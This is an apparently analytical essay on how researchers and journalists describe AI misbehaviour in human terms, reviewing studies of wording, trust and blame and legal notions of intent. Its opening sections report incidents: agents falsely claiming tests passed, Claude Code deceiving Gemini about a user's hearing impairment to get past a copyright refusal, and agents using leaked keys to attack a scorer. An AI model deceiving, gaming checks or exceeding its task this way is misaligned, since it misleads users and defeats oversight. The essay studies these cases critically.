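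CLTR counted cases in which an AI system acted against its user's intentions, deceived someone, or did both. An agent that openly deleted a database against instructions could therefore count as a scheming-related incident. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes a narrower standard that requires the model to act covertly and excludes open refusals. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case separately for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Of its 44 cases, 25 involve both, and only five involve steps by the agent that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Separate scores are more informative than a single count, but judging that an agent knowingly exceeded its task still requires evidence of what it had registered.

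Common Dreams, a news site, describes one of CLTR's cases. A user wanted a transcript of a YouTube video, and Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, asked Google's model Gemini to help. To get around copyright restrictions, Claude Code led Gemini to believe that the user had a hearing impairment. The false claim addressed a particular obstacle, so it is better evidence of a means to an end than most false statements. But to learn whether Claude Code would have made the claim anyway, someone would have to rerun the exchange without Gemini's refusal. Other users reported agents that pretended to have finished tasks they could not do. These cases resemble the false "All tests pass", and a reader cannot tell from a screenshot whether the agent had an aim, followed a habit or misread a result.

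People are more likely to post a startling failure than an uneventful session, so we cannot estimate how often agents misbehave from 700 cases among 180,000 transcripts. The increase is also hard to interpret because, as Trowers & Hamlins notes, it coincided with the launch of more agentic models. If five times as many people used such agents and the same share of sessions went wrong, the number of reports would rise about fivefold without any model becoming more deceptive. Publicity could also increase the number of reports. Users cannot report a deception they never notice, so the collection probably overrepresents clumsy deceptions. A post may also leave out the instructions that led to the behaviour.

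Bordoloi, a columnist, objects that CLTR's report relies more on its language than on its data. This criticism is fair if "scheming" is supposed to identify a motive, but it matters less to someone whose files an agent has deleted, since the loss is real whatever caused it.

### What incidents add to experiments

The Hugging Face incident is not open to one criticism of Anthropic's blackmail experiments, that the researchers wrote the motive into the story. Nobody gave these agents a character or threatened to replace them, and they made up their own names on the board. They worked for days and changed their methods when they met unplanned obstacles. Few experimenters would have thought to test whether agents avoid looking at the right answer.

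The incident happened during a test with some safeguards switched off and impossible tasks, so it is poor evidence of how often agents would behave this way for customers. CLTR's cases come from ordinary use, but usually lack the full record that made METR's analysis possible. Neither source includes a comparison in which only the supposed motive changed. An experimenter could recreate the July situation by giving another model an impossible task and a shared message board, and telling only half of the agents how the scoring works. The results would show whether that model attacks to get past a scorer, but would be only indirect evidence about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

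## Studies of wording and of how readers take it

METR's report called the agents that attacked Hugging Face "motivated", and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience described cases that users had posted online as "scheming". Readers may infer more from such words than the investigators meant. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a policy commentary, warns that human-like wording can make people trust AI systems too much and can draw responsibility away from the companies that build and deploy them. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested both claims on readers, and other researchers have measured how common such wording is.

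### Counting human-like wording

English speakers normally use "he" or "she" for a person and "it" for a thing. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, turned this habit into a measure. Their program removes the name of a technology from a sentence and uses RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in blanks, to estimate how probable each pronoun would be in its place. With the shortest list of pronouns, the score is

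A = ln[(P(he) + P(she)) ÷ P(it)]

For example, "The coding agent lied about the tests" becomes "___ lied about the tests". If RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.48 and "it" a probability of 0.06, the ratio is 8 and the score is ln 8, or about 2.1. For "The coding agent printed an incorrect result", the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.40, which gives a score of about −2.1. A score of zero means that a human pronoun and "it" are equally likely. In a random sample of the sentences that Cheng and colleagues collected, the average score was −3.28, so "it" was typically about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun.

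Two members of the team also judged 400 sentences without seeing the scores, and the sentences they considered anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. But the score depends on how a sentence is framed, not on what it claims. One high-scoring example begins "Large language models don't actually think", while a sentence about AI models that can mimic human cognition scores low. Another high-scoring sentence describes software that "must decide" whether to admit or reject a computing job, which is an ordinary and accurate description. A high score is therefore not evidence that a description is false, and rewording the sentence about the coding agent to lower its score would not make it true.

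Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to about 600,000 abstracts of papers in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and to about 55,000 in computational linguistics. Average scores rose over time in both collections, and papers about language models scored higher than others. But among the ten largest fields in the first collection, scores rose only in machine learning, so part of the overall increase came from the growing number of machine-learning papers. Nearly 14,000 news headlines and opening lines that cited papers in the first collection scored higher than the abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly over time.

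In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) counted the abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero. Among 158,847 computer-science abstracts that mentioned a system, network or model, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

"Learn" and "achieve" are among the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, so 48% is not the share of papers that attribute intentions to a model. The trend within each collection is more informative than any single percentage, because the level also seems to depend on the collection. In the archive of computational linguistics papers, the share grew from 5% in 2007 to only 11% in 2022, although Cheng and colleagues found that computational linguistics scored highest of the ten large fields in their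 other collection.

In November 2025, four researchers published a study of verbs such as "thinks" and "knows" used with "AI" or "ChatGPT" in news articles. Their collection contained more than 20 billion words from 20 countries, according to Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It’s Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous*. News From The States reports that they were surprised that journalists did not typically describe AI in human terms, and that even "learns" did not always portray the technology as a person when read in context. SciTechDaily reports that the researchers left open whether rare uses might still have "an outsized effect" on how people think about AI.

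Counts of human-like wording differ widely, partly because counting every active verb finds far more of it than counting only verbs such as "thinks" and "wants". *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* found that 45.5% of news articles centred on language models presented the technology as something that acts, but only 8.8% used explicitly mental terms. A headline can also make AI seem independent without any mental verb, so *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study of 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers, built an index of how autonomous and opaque the headlines make AI look.

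### Do mental verbs make people trust AI too much?

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote two short advertisements for each of 16 invented products, such as a legal adviser and a self-driving lorry, one with human-like wording and one without. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, with one advertisement of each kind. Some chose the product they would rather trust for their own use, some chose the one they thought would give its users better output, and some answered both questions.

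The wording made almost no difference overall. Participants picked the product with the human-like description in 51.0% of choices about their own use (2,544 of 4,985) and 50.9% of choices about output (2,529 of 4,968). Neither result differed significantly from an even split. With nearly 5,000 choices of each kind, a large average effect would very likely have been detected.

Inie and colleagues also compared kinds of wording, including mental verbs such as "know" and "decide". In their first study, participants placed more trust in products described with these verbs, which received 56.5% of the choices about personal use. But the verbs appeared only in advertisements for recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the second study, the researchers used them for tutoring and shopping products instead, and the figure fell to 49.8%. Participants still preferred human-like wording for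 recommendation systems and personal assistants, at about 55%, although it now described the products as acting rather than thinking. The preference therefore seems to depend more on the type of product than on mental verbs. For drones in the first study, participants significantly preferred the plainer descriptions. Inie and colleagues made many comparisons, so a few of the differences may be due to chance.

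However, choosing between two advertisements differs from relying on a system. Some participants commented that they distrusted both products and had picked the one that could do less damage. The experiment also could not measure excessive trust, meaning more trust than a system's reliability justifies, because the products were invented and had no actual reliability. It is good evidence that human-like descriptions do not generally attract trust, but it does not show how such descriptions affect people who use a real system that makes mistakes.

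Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, came closer to this. They based three videos on Dennett's three stances. One explained how language models generate text, another described the tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions with agency and intentions. In the first experiment, 470 American adults without specialised knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or no video. They then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

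People who had watched the companion video attributed these capacities to language models more fully than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos changed some attitudes, such as trust in what the models produce, but not beliefs about mental capacities. The researchers had planned group sizes to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller effect. Nine months later, a second experiment with 604 people repeated the findings about mental capacities and added a task in which participants looked up facts with a language model's help. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

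This last result does concern excessive trust, because a contradictory answer gives the reader a reason for doubt. It suggests that explaining the mechanism can make people more careful. It does not show that replacing "knows" with "outputs" would do the same, because the videos lasted nearly five minutes and gave viewers information as well as different words. The companion video also said that language models might be social partners, a message that a single verb in a news report rarely conveys so explicitly.

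The kind of mental capacity people attribute to a system may also affect how much they trust it. Freire and colleagues describe a preregistered study of ChatGPT by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming. People who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings were slightly less likely to. Those who attributed more consciousness to it were not more likely to take its advice. These are correlations, and people may credit ChatGPT with knowledge because its advice has served them well. But if the attributions do influence trust, "the model knows" is riskier than "the model feels". "The model schemed" might reduce trust, since it portrays the system as both capable and dishonest.

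Some of the support for the claim about trust comes from research on how systems are designed, not how they are described. Brookings points to realistic voices, names and displays of emotion, which can make a system seem more human and more trustworthy. Hearing such a voice throughout a conversation may affect a user even if every article he has read about the product used strictly mechanical language. There is only weak evidence that mental verbs in written descriptions cause excessive trust by themselves.

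### Does blame move from companies to machines?

Grammar affects how much readers blame people, which is good reason to expect it to affect how much they blame AI systems. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, participants read about a Mrs Smith who set fire to a tablecloth while reaching for a napkin. They blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, when they read that "she toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Other researchers have since replicated the result.

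In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) ran a similar study with AI. In their story, a language model called "Dr. A.I." recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold that put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on what it "knew", and then "made an error". In the instrument version, the company had designed it to give good advice, and the system generated the dangerous recommendation. The final sample of 122 students rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients on separate scales from 1 to 100.

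| Who is responsible | Average rating, agent wording | Average rating, instrument wording |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Both differences are very small, about 0.02 standard deviations for the AI and 0.12 for the company. Averages can hide a pattern here, because many students answered 0, 50 or 100, so Petersen and Almor used a statistical model suited to such answers. They found that the effect of wording on how responsible students held the AI depended on the students' experience of AI (p = 0.032). Students with little experience held it more responsible when they read the agent version, and those with more experience did not. Experience mattered far more than wording. The least experienced quarter gave the AI an average of 59.6 and the most experienced quarter 33.8.

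Petersen and Almor also conclude that the agent wording made all the students hold the company less responsible, especially those with more experience. Critics of anthropomorphic language fear this effect most, but it is hard to reconcile with the averages, which differ slightly in the opposite direction. In a model where the effect of wording varies with experience, the main figure for wording usually describes people at one level of experience, not the whole group. The finding needs a larger study before anyone relies on it. The two stories also differed in content. Only the instrument version said that the advice drew on the company's data, which gives readers another reason to hold the company responsible.

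A Vanderbilt University thesis, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, found no significant difference in blame or trust between an AI described in human terms and one described in mechanical terms. Participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform, either a human or one of these AIs, whose incorrect medical advice cost a user money. They blamed the human adviser less than the AI and trusted him more. People who attributed deeper human qualities to the AI tended to blame the platform less, which fits the critics' claim. But these people may have differed from the others in many ways, and changing the description alone did not produce the same shift.

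Readers can also blame a machine without excusing anybody. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews an experiment based on publicised AI failures. When the story described a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but their judgements of the organisation, programmers and users did not change in the same way. In another experiment, people assigned responsibility to both developers and users, and expected developers to pay more. Petersen and Almor's separate scales likewise allowed a student to give everyone 100. Testing whether blame shifts from one party to another requires giving people a fixed amount to divide. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* does this with mock jurors, comparing how they divide fault when they can assign some to the AI and when they cannot.

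Studies of blame can also vary what the AI does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), for example, examines how people judge the contributions of an AI system, its users and its developers to a harm. If readers blame a system more because it acted without instructions, they are responding to a difference in the events. Showing that the wording misled them requires comparing two accounts of the same events. So far, such comparisons offer little support for the claim that mental verbs shift blame away from companies, but they do not rule it out, because one used a small group of students and each tested a single story about bad medical advice.

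### Readers who know the technology

Safety researchers write mainly for one another, and the experiments provide little evidence about such readers. Chen and colleagues excluded people with specialised knowledge. In Petersen and Almor's sample, the median student rated their experience of AI at 10 out of 100, so even those classed as "more experienced" were hardly experts. Inie and colleagues found that participants' knowledge of computers made no significant difference to which descriptions they preferred, but someone can know computers well without having studied language models.

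Petersen and Almor recount an experiment by Kopp and colleagues in which factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when a text called it Paul and said that it "waits patiently" during the lunch break. A later study with technology students did not find this effect. Greater familiarity with robots or the somewhat different methods might explain the difference.

Ibrahim and Cheng suspect that specialists are affected in a subtler way. They argue that researchers who think of models in human terms assume, for example, that a model should reason in words, and so neglect methods that let it work directly with its internal states. They acknowledge that the human comparison has also been productive, since it helped inspire prompting models to reason step by step. Their counts show that the wording has spread, but not that it caused anyone to overlook an alternative. The assumption could equally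 have come first and led to the wording. None of these experiments has given specialists two accounts of the same log, one saying that the agent "schemed" and one listing its actions, and compared how well the specialists predict the agent's next actions from each.

Professionals have misjudged AI, though not always because of how it was described. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, recounts how several large news outlets reported in January 2026 that xAI was fixing its safeguards after its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of girls. Their source was an apology that Grok had posted because a user asked for one. xAI itself had issued no such statement. In a copyright case against Google, lawyers cited as evidence that its model Gemini had "confirmed" being trained on a certain novel, although a model normally has no access to a record of its training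 data.

Ball blames anthropomorphism for both mistakes, and headlines such as "Grok apologizes" did spread the first to readers. But the journalists had already mistaken the post for a company statement when they wrote them. The apology was in the first person and looked official, and a rule against mental verbs in their own copy would not have helped them discover that a user had told Grok to write it.

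## The dispute over anthropomorphic words in safety research

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a researcher hopes a program does. Someone who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to show and may mislead many people, including himself. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes this passage in its case against describing AI in human terms.

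McDermott's warning applies to research on models' internal states. Suppose a researcher finds a state that is active just before the coding agent prints "All tests pass", and labels it "intent to end the session". The state might only be a prediction, so she would do better to call it F0034 until she has shown that it selects different messages under different rules. But McDermott allowed that a researcher could earn the name, and he was writing about people who named code they had written themselves. The coding agent's developers did not write a routine called "DECEIVE". They find false reports in the logs and need a description that helps them predict the next one, which a serial number would not do.

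### The quarrel over the Hugging Face agents

METR's investigators had concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face incident mainly sought information about the scorer. On 29 August 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident in what he called plain English in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026). He described three successive "civilizations" of agents and compared two of their coordinators to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. He wrote that agents "became giddy with excitement" when they found the message board, and that their first hours of failure probably felt like a week to them.

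Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called Dwarkesh Patel's account "dangerously misleading". *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of his statement. Seth wrote that agents do not experience time or anything else, and do not assume, think or want things. He compared the way they follow their code to water running downhill. Sriram Krishnan, who became a White House adviser on AI in 2025, recommended Patel's post for its timeline but objected that the agents were not civilisations and had no desires, just as a thread running on a computer's processor has none.

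The argument began a day before Patel's post, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, described agents as "suiciding" for the benefit of the swarm. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, answered that people working on AI safety should stay rigorous and stop using loaded terms such as "suicide" and "self-sacrificing" to describe an agent's shutdown.

Others thought that avoiding such words was the greater danger. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon granted that human comparisons bring some bad abstractions, but argued that "a mental picture of guys living in computers" prepares people better for the future. Henry Shevlin, another philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of "insufficient anthropomorphism", writing that people who think of these systems only as tools will imagine them as more passive and less clever than they are. In *How AI's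 humans talk about human-like AI*, a survey of the dispute for Nosian Magazine, Hurley (2026) found that a person's employer does not predict their side. Shevlin and Kasirzadeh disagree but work for the same company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, insists that the technology is a tool.

Patel replied to his critics in an addendum, quoted in Wright's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (2026). He saw no value in refusing to speak of intention and motivation when behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

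This defence covers only some of his words. "Giddy" and "felt" attribute experiences to the agents, "died" and "civilization" compare them to living things and societies, and "assumed" and "discovered" attribute states that guide behaviour. Seth rejects all of these words because the agents are neither conscious nor alive. That is reason enough to reject "died", but it is reason enough to reject "assumed" only if assuming something requires consciousness, which functionalists deny.

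When Patel wrote that the agents "naturally assumed" a checker would catch cheating, he explained why they avoided answers they already had. Seth could give the same explanation in other words, for instance by reporting that the agents wrote repeatedly about such a checker and then withheld the answers. But the comparison with water omits this explanation, since water does not take another route because of something in a published paper. The phrase "giddy with excitement" adds nothing to the explanation. One would expect models trained on human writing to use capital letters and exclamation marks, as these agents did, whether or not they felt anything.

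In September, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, published an essay that called current systems "sequence completion engines, internally hollow". *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike* (Metz, 2026) reports that he mainly criticized Anthropic, whose training document he believes encourages Claude to think of itself as a real entity with preferences. He argued that swarms like the one in July would be more dangerous if they operated "under the assumption" that their welfare and rights were under attack.

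No experiment on rhymes or flags counts against calling a model "hollow" if the word means without experience. The rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku does count against it if the word means without internal states that direct later output. In his warning, Suleyman also predicts what agents would do by supposing that they assume something, which is difficult to do with a system that lacks such states. Arya Jakkli, a safety researcher, replied that telling a model it is not conscious is also risky, because models often misbehave when developers push them towards an extreme view. He and Suleyman disagree about the words developers should train a model on, so avoiding mental terms in research papers would not resolve their disagreement.

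The literary scholar Leif Weatherby made the argument in The New York Times in October. In *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*, Weatherby (2026) accepts some human comparisons. He says his dog loves him and addresses a chatbot as "you" without meaning it is alive. But he objects to explanations such as one Anthropic's researchers took from *King Lear*, in which Edmund, whom others call base, decides to become worse. The researchers thought a model that learns to "cheat" in one area might similarly take on the identity of a wrongdoer and misbehave more widely.

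Stated without Edmund, that prediction is that a model rewarded in training for passing tests it has not really solved will also misbehave more often in unrelated tasks. Experimenters can check this, though a positive result would not show that the model sees itself as wicked. The comparison with Edmund may still help a researcher think of the experiment.

Weatherby considers even "reward hacking" a problematic term, whereas Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, offers it as the sober alternative to Patel's dramatic language. Critics of anthropomorphic language therefore disagree about which words are anthropomorphic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the agents as "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The words "to solve" still attribute a purpose to the agents, although the phrase mentions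 no feelings.

### Do the words overstate the evidence?

Olson points out that Patel relied heavily on what the agents wrote. One of them produced the words "gut says… sacrifice", but this is not evidence that it felt anything or had a concept of death. Internal evidence can also mislead. Fernando (2026), in *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, discusses Anthropic's finding that a representation of fear in Claude becomes more active as a user mentions larger doses of the painkiller Tylenol. He compares this with a conversation about Paris, which activates representations of food although the model is not hungry. A representation of deception might likewise be active because the model is reading about deception rather than deceiving anyone.

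The best reply is that mental terms can improve predictions. *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026) compares two explanations of the July attack. One is that the agents decided to work together towards their goals. The other is that they were algorithms whose training data had conditioned them to act in certain ways. Both fit the facts, but Goedecke argues that only the first leads us to expect a hierarchy of planners and workers, arguments between agents, or help for the group at an agent's own expense. He also argues that "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move by the chess program better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers".

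Goedecke's Stockfish example justifies "trying" but not "giddy" or "brave", because the program is human-like only in selecting moves that serve an end. His claim that human-likeness explains the whole episode is also too easy to confirm. People sometimes cooperate and sometimes refuse, so the claim would have fit agents that did either. Costa's appeal to coherence had the same weakness. Comparing agents with people can also produce wrong predictions. A person who sacrifices himself gives up the rest of his life, while an agent that ends its session early gives up what is left of a limited budget, so someone who pictures people in the computer may expect far more reluctance than the agents have.

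The coding agent example shows what we lose when we drop terms for purposes. Suppose an operator reads only that the software tends to print "All tests pass" after tests have failed. She might change the scaffolding so that only "Verified: no failures" closes a session. If the software prints whatever closes the session, it will soon print the new phrase. A report that it printed the old phrase "in order to end the task" would have warned her of this, and she might have made the scaffolding check the test results itself. But if the false reports came from habit, the same words would have led her to expect an adaptation that never happens. A mental term improves prediction only when it is true, so researchers can't use its predictive value to justify applying it before they have tested whether it is true.

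### Do the words shift responsibility?

The economist Christian Catalini replied to Patel that the agents did not want to escape or sacrifice themselves. He told readers to "follow the money", arguing that AI companies are in a race and that security slows them down. Salvaggio (2026) uses the title of *The System From Nowhere* to describe talk about AI that leaves out its designers. A Los Angeles Times opinion article, *The real danger of AI is treating it like a human* (2026), criticizes companies for often behaving as if their AI were a curious child that had "learned" something unexpected.

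Goedecke replies that if a group of overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without denying that the interns had intentions. He is puzzled that Salvaggio (2026), in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, explains how agents work and then ends by blaming the company for poor safeguards, as if anyone who spoke of the agents' goals would disagree.

The reply is logically right. Patel also assigns a good deal of blame himself. He calls AI training "kinda sloppy", notes that OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, and says the company seems to have "gotten lazy" about checking answers. But a reader may remember Alexander the Great and forget the faulty checks, and the reply does not address this problem of emphasis. Experiments have found little evidence that mental verbs shift blame in this way, though they have not ruled it out.

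A plain technical account can reveal other failures. Marcus quotes the investor Jared Kubin, who describes the message board as agents writing text files to a shared drive that OpenAI had given them permission to change. He adds that the agents did not have to trick anybody at Hugging Face, because they found 14 working access keys in public code. This account suggests remedies that a study of the agents' motives would not, but it does not explain why they looked for keys when they could already calculate the flags. An investigator needs both kinds of explanation, because the race between companies that Catalini describes might explain why the safeguards were weak, and the agents' goals might explain what they did after getting past them.

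Attributing everything an AI system does to the company can also mislead readers. *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an advice column for reporters in Columbia Journalism Review, refers to "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face", which a hurried reader could take to mean that staff had ordered it. The columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, mocks phrases such as "escape containment" by applying them to a young relative who had worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. She writes that the child had "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation". The comparison makes the behavior sound less dramatic, but it doesn't show that an AI system lacks intentions, because the child intended to get online.

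### Do the words confer moral standing?

Seth also fears that talk of agents dying will encourage calls for AI rights. Fernando thinks public belief in conscious AI would lead to concern for its welfare and then to legal personhood, which companies could use to protect themselves from liability.

Goedecke answers that saying an agent "wanted" something means only that it behaved as a conscious person with that desire would. Hamlet is not conscious either, but people reasonably say that he wants justice. This example shows that such sentences make sense, but not that they are true of software, since it is true only within the play that Hamlet wants justice. Goedecke's reply works for "intended", which a writer can define without mentioning experience, but not for "suffered", which implies experience on any ordinary understanding.

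Goedecke adds that nobody knows whether conscious machines are possible, so it is not obvious that AI systems lack consciousness. Calling a system conscious or calling it a tool is not evidence either way. Judging whether an AI system deserves moral concern requires evidence about whether it has experiences, and tests of whether it selects means to an end do not provide this by themselves.

Critics also worry about how anthropomorphic language affects people. In a set of slides, Bender (2025) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1985 that those who talk about machines in human terms also come to talk about people in mechanical ones. His example was writing on computer-assisted learning that reduced education to the training of reflexes. A functional definition of intention applies to people and machines alike, but one can say that a clerk and a program both select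 means to an end without claiming that this is all there is to the clerk.

### Four ways to write the sentence

Bender and Inie want writers to avoid mental terms altogether. Their *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026) recommends describing systems by what people build or use them to do, assigning agency to the users, and avoiding metaphors about cognition. They admit that the results can be longer and a little clunky. Hackaday's *How To Talk To A Machine Without Anthropomorphising It* (2026) lists some of their substitutes, such as "automatic transcription" for "speech recognition" and "input" for "prompt". They also suggest "undesirable output" for "hallucination", though they concede that it isn't quite right. One of Hackaday's readers complained that most of the substitutes are wrong or too general. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the Associated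 Press similarly tells journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and advises them to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect.

This is good advice for describing products, but it is hard to apply to behaviour that nobody wanted. "Students use ChatGPT to draft essays" correctly identifies the students as the agents. Nobody used the coding agent to produce a false test report, so there is no user's purpose to name. The phrase "undesirable output" also covers a false report that serves an end, a misread result and a rude reply, which need different fixes.

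*Not a goal, a goal-like behavior* proposes keeping the mental noun and adding a suffix. In the discussion below it, a commenter tried similar wording on undisputed cases. "The bird laid an egg" became "The bird exhibited ovipositing behavior", "The bomb exploded" became "The bomb exhibited explosion-like behavior", and a computer that had made a calculation "exhibited calculation-like behavior". The first rewording is merely pompous, but the other two are misleading because they suggest that the bomb did not really explode and the computer did not really calculate.

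The commenter asked when a writer may drop the suffix "-like". The proposal had made this depend on whether the model invented the goal itself, since a model can show goal-like behaviour without having done so. Its author conceded that, by this standard, a computer would only ever show calculation-like behaviour, because people designed the procedure. The author then proposed dropping the suffix once someone has proved that the thing has the capacity the plain word implies, a test that the bird, the bomb and the computer all pass. Another commenter thought that the most advanced language models pass too, because researchers have found internal states linked to cases in which a model represents one answer and gives another. The author replied that this evidence was not yet proof, and that the standard of proof was deliberately high but not exactly defined.

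If nobody can say what a system needs in order to have a goal, "goal-like" shows that the writer is being cautious but not what the system lacks. The suffix is more useful in medicine, where a doctor who writes "flu-like symptoms" describes a pattern without naming its cause, and a known test can identify the virus. "Goal-like" could be equally useful if writers specified a test for when to call something a goal.

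A researcher can also use a mental term and say what she means by it, or use it without explanation, as Patel did. This gives four versions of the example sentence.

1. Mechanical: Two tests failed. The software then printed "All tests pass", and the scaffolding closed the session.
2. With the suffix: The software showed goal-like behaviour by printing a report of success that closed the session.
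3. With a functional definition: The software said the tests had passed in order to end the task. By this we mean that a state representing the end of the session selected the message as a means of reaching it. We make no claim about experience.
4. Unqualified: The coding agent said the tests had passed in order to end the task.

| Version | What it claims | What it predicts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
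| Mechanical | A sequence of events | Nothing about sessions with other rules | Whether closing the session had anything to do with the message |
| With the suffix | The output looks as if it served a goal | Perhaps another message under other rules | Whether the doubt concerns the cause, the origin of the goal or experience |
| With a functional definition | A certain kind of state caused the message | A report of failure, if the system registers that only this closes the session | How strong the evidence for that state is |
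| Unqualified | Any of the pattern, functional and subject readings | The same report of failure, and perhaps impatience or a cover-up | Which reading the writer has evidence for |

A single log can establish only the mechanical version, so that version is the right choice for a first report of an incident. A writer can improve it by adding results from other sessions, for example that the software printed a report of failure whenever that was the only way to close the session. The description then contains all the behavioural evidence for a purpose, and readers have to generalise from it themselves.

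The functional version makes the most specific claim, so it is the easiest to prove wrong. It also satisfies McDermott, as long as the researcher states the definition before looking for evidence. If she has only logs, she should present the claim as a hypothesis. The version's weakness is that headlines repeat "in order to end the task" without the definition. The phrase can also become separated from its definition within a single report, as in the one that Costa criticised.

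Anthropomorphic words used without qualification cause little trouble among people who already agree on what they mean. Chess players who say that Stockfish is trying to protect its king do not disagree about whether it feels anxious. Safety researchers lack that agreement about language models, and their readers agree even less. "We don't have other words," the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Metz. That is a good reason to keep "in order to", since every substitute is longer or vaguer, but it does not justify writing "giddy".

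### How the law attributes intent

Courts regularly attribute intentions without seeing into anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Gervais and Nay cite the case to argue that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, not to describe a mental state.

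American statutes on electronic commerce allow software to form a contract without anyone reviewing it at the time. The intent comes from the decision to use the software for transactions. Courts convict corporations of crimes even though corporations have no minds. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American states, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, and courts usually infer which one applies from the defendant's conduct and the circumstances.

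Gervais and Nay would extend this practice to AI. A court could treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. This is easier for contracts than for crimes. The Model Penal Code defines purpose in terms of a person's "conscious object", so a prosecutor could not simply apply the term to software.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), instead compare AI programs to agents that lack intentions but create risks of harm. According to Gervais and Nay, Ayres and Balkin say the law can deal with something that has no intentions either by ascribing an intention to it anyway or by holding people to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Gervais and Nay cite them as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that a system without mental states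 cannot have intentions and that responsibility must always lead back to a human being. The two pairs differ less in practice than this label suggests, because both look for a human being or a company to hold responsible.

Suppose the programmer relies on "All tests pass" and delivers the software, and a client loses money when it fails. Under Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness standard, a court would ask whether the coding agent's developer had taken reasonable care, for instance by testing for false reports and warning customers about them. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the court could also ask whether to treat the false report as an intentional misrepresentation and attribute it to the developer, which might make different remedies available. Under either approach, the court would not have to decide whether the agent had a mind, or even whether an internal state had selected the message.

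Legal attribution is therefore a better answer to the objection about responsibility than to the question about intention. Companies can be liable even if nobody says their systems "wanted" anything. But a safety researcher cannot cite a judgment as evidence that a system had a purpose. A court might impute an intention to mislead even if the message came from habit, or find the developer merely negligent even if some state in the agent had selected the message as a way to end the session.
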